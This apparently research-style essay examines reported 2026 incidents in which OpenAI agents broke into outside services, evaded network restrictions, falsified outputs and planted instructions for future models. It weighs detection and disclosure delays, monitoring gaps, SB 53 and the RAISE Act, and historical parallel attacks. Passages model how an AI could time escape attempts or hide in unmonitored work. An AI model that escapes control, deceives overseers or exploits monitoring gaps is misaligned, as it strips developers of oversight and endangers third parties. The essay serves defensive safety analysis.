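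The public learned of the incident after 98 days. OpenAI didn't know about it for the first 54. The July catch probably shortened that part of the delay, because OpenAI might never have reviewed the June records otherwise. For the next 30 days, OpenAI knew and the Australian government didn't. OpenAI could restrict its own agents during that time, but only the government could check whether anybody else had got into the portal the same way.

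OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about incidents by late September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the company had notified more than 100 by 23 October. The incidents ranged from logging in to online services without permission to getting around paywalls, and most were presumably far less serious than an escape. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the attack on Hugging Face was still the most severe event the company had seen.

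Outsiders made some of the discoveries public before OpenAI did. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* cites an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and decided not to disclose it. The company later said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

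In the wiki case, unlike the Australian one, OpenAI's staff had noticed what the agents did and judged it minor. If OpenAI had published the case in the spring, Anthropic and Google would have had a reason to examine their own tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI responded to the criticism on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers behaviour that falls short of a security breach, and published six reports at the same time. In one, an unreleased model gave an agent in training unauthorised instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal its cheating. Other cases included models that inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. A developer that stops only the model it has caught would leave such instructions in place for the next one. OpenAI said the six reports were not a full account of the cases it knew about and cautioned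 against using them to judge how often such behaviour occurs.

Nine days later, the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer, though it found no evidence of a compromise. The same day, Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed Transluce's finding, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

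### What OpenAI paused and what kept running

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its second pause came in late September. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | How long the stop lasted |
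|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Immediately after the July attack | OpenAI restored a limited service fairly quickly, then decided case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Between the July attack and 18 August | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Already on hold by 18 August | Beyond 18 August, while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs |
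| The training run in which an agent reached the internet | 20 September | Permanently |
| All other training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 25 or 26 September | Until 1 October |

During the first pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI used the smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked before going ahead with the largest run. This order was sensible, but it meant OpenAI was still training models while it was finding out whether its safeguards were good enough.

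OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI might have paused some of the same work even without the attack, so the pause can't be attributed entirely to catching it.

OpenAI wrote of the slowdown's "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Commercial pressure could tempt a company to reduce this monitoring once the incident is no longer in the news.

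### The incident of September 2026

The second pause followed an incident that OpenAI's new safeguards should have prevented. An agent in a training run got limited internet access through a gap in the company's network restrictions. While working on a search task, it used that access to ask a public chatbot questions. This was much less serious than an escape, but OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet when it argued that the run was safe.

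The incident happened on 20 September, the date OpenAI gives in its incident report, as described by Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* incorrectly dates it to 2 September. OpenAI later said it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

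OpenAI stopped only the affected run for the full 11 days, starting on 20 September. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Condon places that decision within hours of the 25 September disclosure about government websites, so the wider pause lasted about six days.

OpenAI detected this incident much faster than the one in July. Its monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' first known action at Hugging Face and the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

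The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and the staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. That is about five times as long as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts allows, if the rule applied to this alert.

The five days before the wider pause matter more for parallel routes. Under the timing model's invented rates, an AI pursuing ten routes in different training runs would have had about an 11% chance of escape if OpenAI had closed all ten when it stopped the first run, less than three hours after the agent reached the internet. The chance would have been about 37% if the other nine had stayed open until the wider pause. Nobody has reported that the other runs contained a coordinated attempt. But OpenAI paused them, evidently because it thought they might share the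 weakness, and they might equally have shared it on 20 September, five days earlier.

OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through the same part of its network. Its monitoring hadn't rated all of these as severely as the company expected. In some, an agent's failure to get the information it wanted was taken as a sign that it hadn't got out, even though its requests had reached outside services. The catch on 20 September therefore helped OpenAI find earlier breaches and led it to correct how it interpreted such alerts.

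The same cases are also evidence that the July repairs closed only some of the routes. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the attack on Hugging Face proved insufficient. OpenAI had reduced the connections that its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when the company later set AI agents to attack the remaining connections, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one that gave them limited internet access.

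OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and said it would start a new training run with more alignment work and testing. The model had tried to get around the restrictions even though its training rewards already correctly penalised this behaviour. This is discouraging for a company that hopes to repair a caught model by penalising what it did, although a single incident can't show how much the penalties had reduced such attempts.

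### Tests of OpenAI's defences in the autumn

Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their isolation, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and published an account on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors.

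That leaves routes that take more effort and routes that the monitors would notice. When the monitors do notice, safety depends on how quickly somebody responds to the alert. In September the response took more than two hours, and OpenAI says it improved its shutdown systems before resuming.

The most important change in October was to train frontier models without any live internet access. In July OpenAI had tried to secure individual connections, and each one it kept was a possible escape route. Cutting off the whole research cluster closes even routes that nobody has found yet, if the separation holds. It does less to stop an AI that takes over computers inside the company, and it doesn't apply to models that OpenAI's staff and customers already use.

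On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of an outside test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Each had sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to look for weaknesses. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this. The published results are a broad summary of a 61-page report to OpenAI, which had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary.

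The researchers also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

How dangerous that gap was depends on whether an AI could recognise it. Suppose the company can't see a quarter of an AI's routes but responds instantly when it detects any of the others. In the timing model, the chance of escape rises only from 10% to about 13%, because a detection on a monitored route closes the unmonitored ones as well. If the AI could tell which work was unmonitored and kept all its routes there, the company would detect none of them, and the chance for ten routes would go back up to 65%. A company should therefore worry less about the exact percentage it can't see than about whether its models can work out which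 work is unmonitored.

OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. It now monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools. In late September, it delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Teams of its strongest models continuously test whether they can get out of the research environment. These tests depend on the models' effort and honesty. A scheming model could report nine weaknesses and hide a tenth, so the company also needs people or more trusted systems to look for weaknesses.

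### Time to disclosure and time to closure

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents did harm their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contained 59 incidents on 30 October, all between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first action in an incident to its public disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version.

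This count comes from a vendor that sells protection against such incidents and so has an interest in drawing attention to them. The ledger also includes software supply-chain attacks as well as escapes.

Using the 70 days as a response delay in the timing model would be a mistake. A company can stop an agent within an hour and say nothing for months, or announce an incident while some routes are still open, and both happened in 2026.

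| Incident | First known action | Known response | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 July | OpenAI shut down the last related model on day 20 | OpenAI admitted responsibility on day 12 |
| OpenAI's September training run | 20 September | OpenAI stopped the run the same day and paused other work on day 5 or 6 | By day 6 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | No date known | Day 98 |
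| Google's three break-ins | May | No date known | At least 110 days later |

OpenAI made its admission about Hugging Face eight days before it shut down the last of the related models. In the Australian portal case, the agent may have finished its work on 18 June. If so, the 98 days don't measure how long OpenAI took to stop it. The delay still matters outside the company, because other developers can't look for a problem until they hear of it.

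The median is uncertain even as a measure of disclosure. The ledger can include a September incident only if the company disclosed it by 30 October, less than 60 days after it happened. Slower disclosures will appear later or never, which pushes the current median down. But the reviews that followed Hugging Face brought up many old incidents in a few months, and these push the median up, even though they are a sign that companies had started to look.

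The missing details may do more harm than the delay. If a developer reports an incident without the root cause, other developers can't tell which of their own escape routes to close. A full public explanation could help an attacker, so it may be better for companies to share the details privately with those who need them.

### More incidents or more searching

The number of incidents made public rose sharply after July, but closer checking can raise that number even when AI agents misbehave less often. Suppose a company's agents cause 20 incidents a month in the spring, and its staff find two of them by checking a tenth of the records. If new safeguards cut the number of incidents to ten a month by the autumn, but staff now check four-fifths of the records, they will find eight a month, four times as many as in the spring.

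Most of the reviews also came too late to prevent the incidents they found. Anthropic's three break-ins, Google's three and the one in Australia had already happened when the public heard of them. How much the reviews help against later attempts depends on what each company changed as a result. Anthropic's halt and OpenAI's removal of internet access are direct evidence of such changes. A letter to one of the more than 100 affected organisations is weaker evidence, because the organisation may not have acted on it.

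Even where a company changed something, it is hard to tell how much safer it became. Its models were growing more capable during the same months, which could hide the benefit of better safeguards. OpenAI also kept many Astra workloads paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, so no group of those workloads continued under the old rules for comparison.

A company could safely compare its environment before and after repairs by keeping an isolated copy of the old one. It would place the same harmless stand-in escape routes in both environments, give the same model the same tasks in each, and count how many routes the model reached and how many the staff closed in time. This would measure the effect of that company's repairs. The effect of OpenAI's catch on the rest of the industry is harder to isolate because Anthropic, Meta and Google all heard about the Hugging Face incident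 in the same week, which left no comparable developer unaware of it.

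## Historical cases in which one discovery exposed parallel operations

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked side by side, but nobody has shown that they planned to escape by several routes at once. Human attackers have planned parallel operations, and the records of three cases, from 2001, 2006 and 2020, are detailed enough to show roughly how long the authorities took to respond after the first discovery and what they stopped.

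### Four aircraft on 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen men hijacked four airliners in the United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, the first report came at 8:19, when a flight attendant on American 11 told the airline about the hijacking.

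| Flight | Takeoff | Likely takeover | Time from first report to takeover | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 7:59 | 8:14 | Already under way | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:14 | 8:42–8:46 | 23–27 minutes | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 8:20 | 8:51–8:54 | 32–35 minutes | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 8:42 | 9:28 | 69 minutes | 10:03 |

Halting all departures within 23 minutes of the first report would have kept United 93 on the ground, and a warning to pilots in that time would have come before all three remaining takeovers. United's first such warning came at 9:19, an hour after the first report, when the dispatcher Ed Ballinger began on his own initiative to message his 16 transcontinental flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide at 9:25. At 9:42, after the last takeover, it ordered every aircraft to land. The order reached almost all of them, and about 4,500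 landed safely.

The controllers had an early clue that there was more than one hijacking. At 8:24, a hijacker on American 11 said over the radio, "We have some planes." The controller couldn't make out the words, and a specialist had to go back to the tape. By the time the Boston control centre confirmed the word "planes" at 9:05, about 40 minutes after the transmission, the second aircraft had already hit the World Trade Center.

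The available information was split between control centres. The controller in Indianapolis who lost track of American 77 hadn't heard about the other hijackings and assumed the plane had crashed. Indianapolis learned of them at about 9:20, nearly half an hour after hijackers took over the flight.

The first hijacking also made the others harder to notice. The controller searching for American 11 was also responsible for United 175, and missed a change in its signal for several minutes. When a manager tried to report the second hijacking, the regional managers were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably the first, and refused to be disturbed. Later, the military sent fighters after American 11 because of a mistaken report that it was still flying. In the timing model, a first detection doesn't change the chance of detecting the other routes. This is too optimistic if the same few people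 have to watch them all.

Ballinger's warning reached the cockpit of United 93 at 9:24. The pilot asked him to confirm it at 9:26, and the hijackers attacked at 9:28. Passengers and crew then learned about the other attacks by telephone. At 9:57 they tried to retake the aircraft, and the hijackers crashed it about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. Everyone on board died, but the hijackers did not reach their target, which the 9/11 Commission believed was the Capitol or the White House.

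The official response therefore stopped none of the three remaining operations, though passengers on one flight stopped theirs. They had time to learn what was happening partly because their flight had left more than 25 minutes late. They also got the news directly and could act on it without permission, whereas the procedure for requesting military help required approval at several levels. The Boston centre bypassed that procedure for American 11 and gave the air defenders nine minutes' notice, the most they received for any of the four aircraft.

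### The aircraft plot of August 2006

In August 2006 British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners flying from Britain to North America before any of the attacks had begun. Accounts of the later trial list as many as seven target flights. Puhl (2011), in *Bombing Transatlantic Airliners*, counts 24 arrests on 9 August and estimates that the attacks could have killed about 2,700 people. The day after the arrests, MPR News reported that the plotters had intended to hold a practice run within two days (*Terrorists had intended practice run within two days*, 2006).

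The arrests removed the suspects the police knew about, and a ban on all liquids in carry-on luggage covered anyone they might have missed. *Twenty Years Later*, published by the Chertoff Group, a consultancy whose staff include former US officials from that time, describes how officials telephoned the heads of airlines and airports late on 9 August to announce that the ban would take effect nationwide within hours. The officials in charge of security at 450 US airports called in extra staff. AviationPros' *Terror Plot Heightens Security at U.S. Airports* (2006) describes the queues on 10 August, where passengers were already throwing away their drinks and toothpaste.

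The general response came extremely quickly after the arrests, but the authorities had discovered the plot earlier. The Chertoff Group recalls that British officials told a small circle in the US government in the days before the arrests, and kept the circle small because a leak could have ruined the operation. The authorities therefore deliberately delayed the general response by at least several days.

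Watching a plot for longer can show investigators more of its members, so they can act against more of them at once. Waiting is reasonable only if investigators can see the operations clearly enough to stop all of them before any succeeds. The same condition applies to a company that has caught its model in one escape attempt and is considering leaving it running to see what else it tries. If the company has only just found out that it was missing things, it has little reason to believe it can stop every other attempt in time.

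The ban also disrupted travel. Britain briefly prohibited almost all hand luggage, and travellers in the United States waited for hours. Within four days the British authorities had lowered the threat level and announced that they would allow one small bag again, though they kept the ban on liquids. They could start with a very broad rule because they could later relax the parts that proved unnecessary.

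### The SolarWinds intrusions

In December 2020 the US government learned that intruders had been inside federal and company networks for months. It later identified them as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service. Their best-known way in was a tampered update of Orion, a network management product made by SolarWinds. The company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update and that the intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

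A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November. On 13 December CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued emergency directive *ED 21-01*, ordering civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion immediately and confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, told the Senate that every agency that had reported using an affected version had taken it offline within 72 hours (*Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, 2021).

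CISA's order covered a broad range of Orion versions. Five days later, the agency published a shorter list of the versions that contained the tampered code. Waiting for that list before acting would have given the intruders five more days.

But the order covered only Orion. Security Magazine's *CISA updates emergency directive for SolarWinds Orion compromise* (2020) reported on 22 December that the agency had evidence of other ways in. Axios' *The long tail of the SolarWinds breach* (2021) relays Wales's estimate, given to *The Wall Street Journal*, that about 30% of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. Wales also said the intruders had got into some victims' Microsoft email and data before they distributed the tampered update.

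Disconnecting Orion could therefore have helped at most about 70% of the victims. In the timing model, an AI with ten routes would have a 32% chance of escape even if the response were instant and had a reach of 70%. The 72-hour figure is impressive, but it measures only how completely the agencies closed one way in.

CISA later widened its response. On 24 December it released a tool for finding compromised accounts in Microsoft's cloud services, which could help however the intruders had first got in. In January it told agencies to search for the intruders' typical methods as well as for the tampered software. Removing intruders who had moved from Orion to other systems took far longer than disconnecting Orion. The guidance that GAO describes gave agencies with signs of such movement until 16 July 2021, seven months after the directive, or 90 days from discovery, to remove the intruders.

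Old records were often missing. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. The tampered updates had been available from late March to early June, but on the day of the directive a 180-day log reached back only to mid-June, so it did not cover the period when an agency had downloaded the update. Of the twelve agencies that reported lessons from this incident and another in 2021, eight said that gaps in their network and log coverage had kept them from responding quickly.

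### Speed and reach in the three cases

| Case | Parallel operations | First discovery to general response | What the response stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | Four hijackings | 83 minutes to the order to land | Official response: none. Passengers: one |
| Aircraft plot, 2006 | As many as seven flights | At least days from discovery, hours from the arrests | All of them |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Fewer than 100 customers compromised through Orion, plus other victims | Two to six weeks to the directive, up to three more days to disconnect | No public count. About 30% of victims had no link to Orion |

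The slowest of the 2001 measures took less than an hour and a half and was too late, while in 2006 the authorities let days pass and still stopped everything, because the operations were at different stages when they were discovered. The hijackers needed minutes to take over an aircraft and less than two hours to finish, whereas the bombers hadn't yet had their practice run. The SolarWinds intruders wanted to keep reading other people's email, so even a response months after they got in could reduce their gains. As in the timing model, a delay is long or short only relative to the time an attempt takes, so the typical delay in past incidents is a poor guide for a company setting a target.

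Responders' own accounts of their speed also need checking, including the response times that AI companies publish about themselves. In 2003 officials of the North American air defence command testified that they had heard about the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 on the morning of 11 September 2001, which would have given the military 47 minutes to respond. The 9/11 Commission compared this with tapes and logs and found that the plane had not yet been hijacked at 9:16, and that the military first heard about the flight after it had crashed. The testimony also suggested that the military had 14 minutes to respond to the aircraft approaching the Pentagon, when it had at most one or two.

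The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember and investigate disasters and dramatic rescues. Suppose the authorities completely stop half of 100 parallel plots, and the public hears about one in ten of those but nine in ten of the rest. The public record would then contain five plots that the authorities stopped and 45 that they didn't, so the success rate would look like 10% instead of 50%. Intrusions that nobody notices would bias the record in the opposite direction. We can learn from three famous cases how a response works or fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often it works.

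### How links between members spread exposure

An organisation that runs several operations has to decide how much its members know about one another. The economics paper *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models this decision. A member who holds damaging information about a colleague can punish that colleague for disloyalty, and this helps criminals cooperate. But if the authorities catch the member, they find the colleague too.

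The paper's main result is that two structures tend to serve the organisation best, depending on how the members' chances of arrest differ. One consists of isolated pairs whose members know about each other. The other is a hierarchy in which the member who is hardest to catch holds the information about the rest.

In a hypothetical parallel plan, six members each have a 10% chance of direct arrest, and each arrest exposes everyone the arrested member knows about.

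| Who knows about whom | Average number caught | Chance that the authorities catch all six |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows about anybody | 0.60 | One in a million |
| Three separate pairs | 1.14 | 0.7% |
| One member knows about the other five | 1.05 | 10% |
| Everybody knows about everybody | 2.81 | 47% |

The pairs and the hierarchy lose about the same number of members on average. But the pairs are much safer for a plan that needs only one success, because the authorities rarely catch everyone.

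Copies of one AI model most closely resemble the case in the last row, even if they never exchange a message, because the developer learns something about all of them by catching one. The developer also knows where most of them are running. If the copies were divided into separate cells, each cell wouldn't know the details of the others' escape routes, but the developer could still tell that the same model was behind them all.

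In the model, the authorities immediately catch everyone whom an arrested member can expose, which overstates their effectiveness because recognition and further arrests take time. Their chances of catching each member are either fixed or depend on how they divide a fixed budget. The model also understates their effectiveness in one way, because it includes nothing like the ban on liquids, which worked against people whom no suspect could have named.

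### When use reveals a capability

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, ask when an attacker should use a secret capability, such as a software flaw that the target hasn't found. Using the capability may reveal it, but if the attacker waits, the target may fix the flaw first.

The paper describes a capability by two probabilities. *Stealth*, *S*, is the chance that the attacker can still use it in the next period after using it now. *Persistence*, *P*, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker leaves it alone. The attacker sees what is at stake in the current period, *s*, before deciding. If *V* is the value of still having the capability in the next period and *w* is the weight the attacker gives to the future, using it now is worth *s* + *wSV* and waiting is worth *wPV*. The attacker should therefore use it when

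s > w(P − S)V

The main result is that an attacker should use a capability readily if it is stealthy, but wait for a more important occasion if it is persistent, meaning it will still work later if left unused.

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each month, the attacker cares equally about all months, and persistence is 90%. If the attacker keeps the capability after half of its uses, it should use it on a roll of four or more. If every use reveals the capability, the attacker should wait for a five or a six. If every use still reveals it but persistence drops to 50%, because the owner repairs or replaces the system more often, the attacker should use it on a two or more.

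Better detection alone could make a patient model wait until much more is at stake. Frequently replacing models and repairing systems would instead encourage early attempts for smaller gains, which are probably safer for an AI developer, so the two kinds of defence work best together.

The SolarWinds intruders behaved roughly as the model predicts. They had a possible way into nearly 18,000 organisations but used it on fewer than 100. Each further victim would have given somebody another chance to notice them. They might also just have picked the victims worth spying on.

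Axelrod and Iliev's formula represents the defender with two fixed probabilities and considers one capability at a time. If the defender would close several routes after seeing one, the attacker has a further reason to wait, because using one route would put all of them at risk. The attacker also has a reason to use the routes together when it acts, since any left for later may be closed. The four flights hijacked on 11 September 2001 were scheduled to depart within 25 minutes of one another. The gap between the first escape attempt a developer sees and the last may likewise be short.

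### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The 2001 attacks could go no faster than the aircraft and people involved. A more capable AI could act much faster than the agents at Hugging Face, which gained wide administrator access in less than 13 hours. Defenders can automate their response too, but this helps little if the response still has to wait for a person to review the evidence, like the specialist who listened to the tape in 2001.

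An AI can also replace the copies it loses. The 2006 plotters couldn't recruit and prepare 24 new people in an afternoon, but a model with access to enough computers could start 24 new copies in that time. The arrests permanently reduced the size of the plot, whereas stopping 24 copies does much less if another copy can start replacements.

AI copies that share their training may not need to communicate to act together. Human plotters have to meet, travel or send messages, which investigators can watch for. Two copies that see the same opportunity might each decide to take it because they reason alike, leaving no message to intercept. However, defenders can rerun the caught copy to learn what the others might do.

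An AI developer's largest advantage over the defenders in these cases is that it can switch the model off. The FAA could order pilots to land but had no control over an aircraft that hijackers were flying. CISA could have a product disconnected but couldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from trying something else. A developer can stop every copy of the model on its own computers, as long as it still controls them, without arresting anyone or grounding thousands of flights. It can also do this on much weaker evidence than an arrest requires. If a copy escapes to a machine elsewhere, the developer loses that advantage and is in much the same position as CISA, warning others and closing ways in while the intruder continues.

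## Laws, company commitments and exercises

A developer that catches its model in an escape attempt can stop every copy on its own computers. California and New York law require it, at most, to file a report. The European Union can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. None of these rules requires a developer to warn its competitors.

### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's equivalent is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

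Both states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. There are four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them, leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

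A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The listed causes include a model evading its developer's control.

A foiled escape attempt usually hurts nobody, so it can count only as the fourth kind. Even if a model escaped by copying its weights to an outside machine, but then did nothing harmful, the developer would have to report the escape only if the model had used deception and the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

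The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. Under the Code, a model copying out its own weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which is a separate category from deaths and injuries.

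| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Duty to stop the model | Duty to warn other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | None | None |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | None | None |
| EU AI Act and Code | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable; the European Commission can order a withdrawal | None |

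If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Earlier drafts of the state laws went further. The law firm Willkie (2025) describes a version of the RAISE Act, since replaced by the final one, that would have barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In its analysis of an earlier draft of California's SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee mentions the technical ability to shut down a model. The enacted law does not require a developer's safety framework to cover that ability.

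Both state laws require a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it responds to critical safety incidents. A company that promised in its framework to stop any model caught trying to escape would therefore be legally bound to do so. But the company chooses the wording and can change it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for any company the requirement covers.

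### The deadlines and the delays of July 2026

California received no mandatory report of the attack on Hugging Face. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI, however, finds it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which has a similar law called SB 315.

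The doubt probably concerns the fourth kind of incident. The agents falsified some outputs, but apparently only in small trials. They were also taking a test designed to bring out hacking, which may or may not count as one designed to bring out deception. A developer deciding whether to report has to resolve these questions itself, and also judge whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

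Suppose the incident had qualified and all three sets of rules had applied. The deadline would have depended on which event started the clock.

| Event that starts the clock | Due in 72 hours | Due in 5 days | Due in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: alert about agents misusing an internal service | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: staff find a break-in to that service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
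| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later, so a reporting deadline counted from 20 July would not have made it act sooner. A deadline counted from either earlier event could have led to a report before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face on 11 July, but only if the deadline was 72 hours or five days.

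The RAISE Act's 72-hour reporting deadline has a better starting point for this purpose than SB 53's deadline. It can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, whereas SB 53 counts from discovery. The difference would not have mattered in early July, because OpenAI's staff treated the break-in as a software fault.

Filing a report also doesn't close any escape routes by itself. In the timing model, if an AI has ten routes and the remaining ones all close when the report is due, its chance of escape is 29% with a 72-hour deadline and 57% with a 15-day deadline, compared with 10% if the response is instant. Developers can and should act much sooner than the law requires them to report.

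In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement because it covers attempts that fail. But this part concerns harm to third parties, so it might not cover an AI that takes over its developer's own computers. OpenAI separately proposed stronger cybersecurity for that case, to prevent models from circumventing internal controls. Neither measure, as quoted, would require a developer to stop a model.

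### Warnings from one organisation to another

California can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. New York can pass them to other government bodies. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. From 2028, New York will publish an annual summary of incidents with the companies' names removed. The summary may help lawmakers, but it will come too late to close an escape route.

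The reports may contain little that another developer could use. Both states ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. In July, the useful detail was the name of an OpenAI server. A developer could include such a detail in its statement, but the states don't ask for it, and the report wouldn't go to the company that needed it.

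California's system is already running. The Office of Emergency Services' page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* sets out developers' duties under SB 53 and describes a centre through which states share cybersecurity information. Officials could perhaps use the centre to warn others about an escaped model, although it was not designed for this.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Sharing this directly could be quicker than going through a government. But the warning known to have prompted another developer to act in July 2026 was OpenAI's public report, which led Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Common Dreams, OpenAI said it was releasing preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened". A public warning reaches everyone, including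 companies that belong to no forum, but it usually has to leave out details that could help an attacker.

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If a model escaped from one country to computers in the other, only the second country's authorities could quickly shut those computers down. The channel can help only if both governments have someone ready to answer and have agreed on what counts as an incident, which the announcement alone does not show.

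Cloud companies may have more useful information than other AI developers. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and open-source intelligence about how outsiders could detect an AI operating beyond human control. They point out that a few cloud providers handle most of the computing that the strongest models need to run, so unusual activity might show up there first. But these providers are not the organisations that currently watch for AI safety risks, and no single institution combines the different kinds of evidence.

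Bollinger and colleagues propose arrangements for sharing data between these companies and independent monitors, as part of an international monitoring body. They acknowledge that public information alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Their methods were untested on real cases, because none had been confirmed when they published in June 2026.

### Whether a developer would stop its model

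In January 2024, Redwood Research thought it plausible that developers would adopt a "catch-then-shut-down plan", under which they would stop using any model they caught trying to escape. Redwood expected some readers to find this absurdly little to ask.

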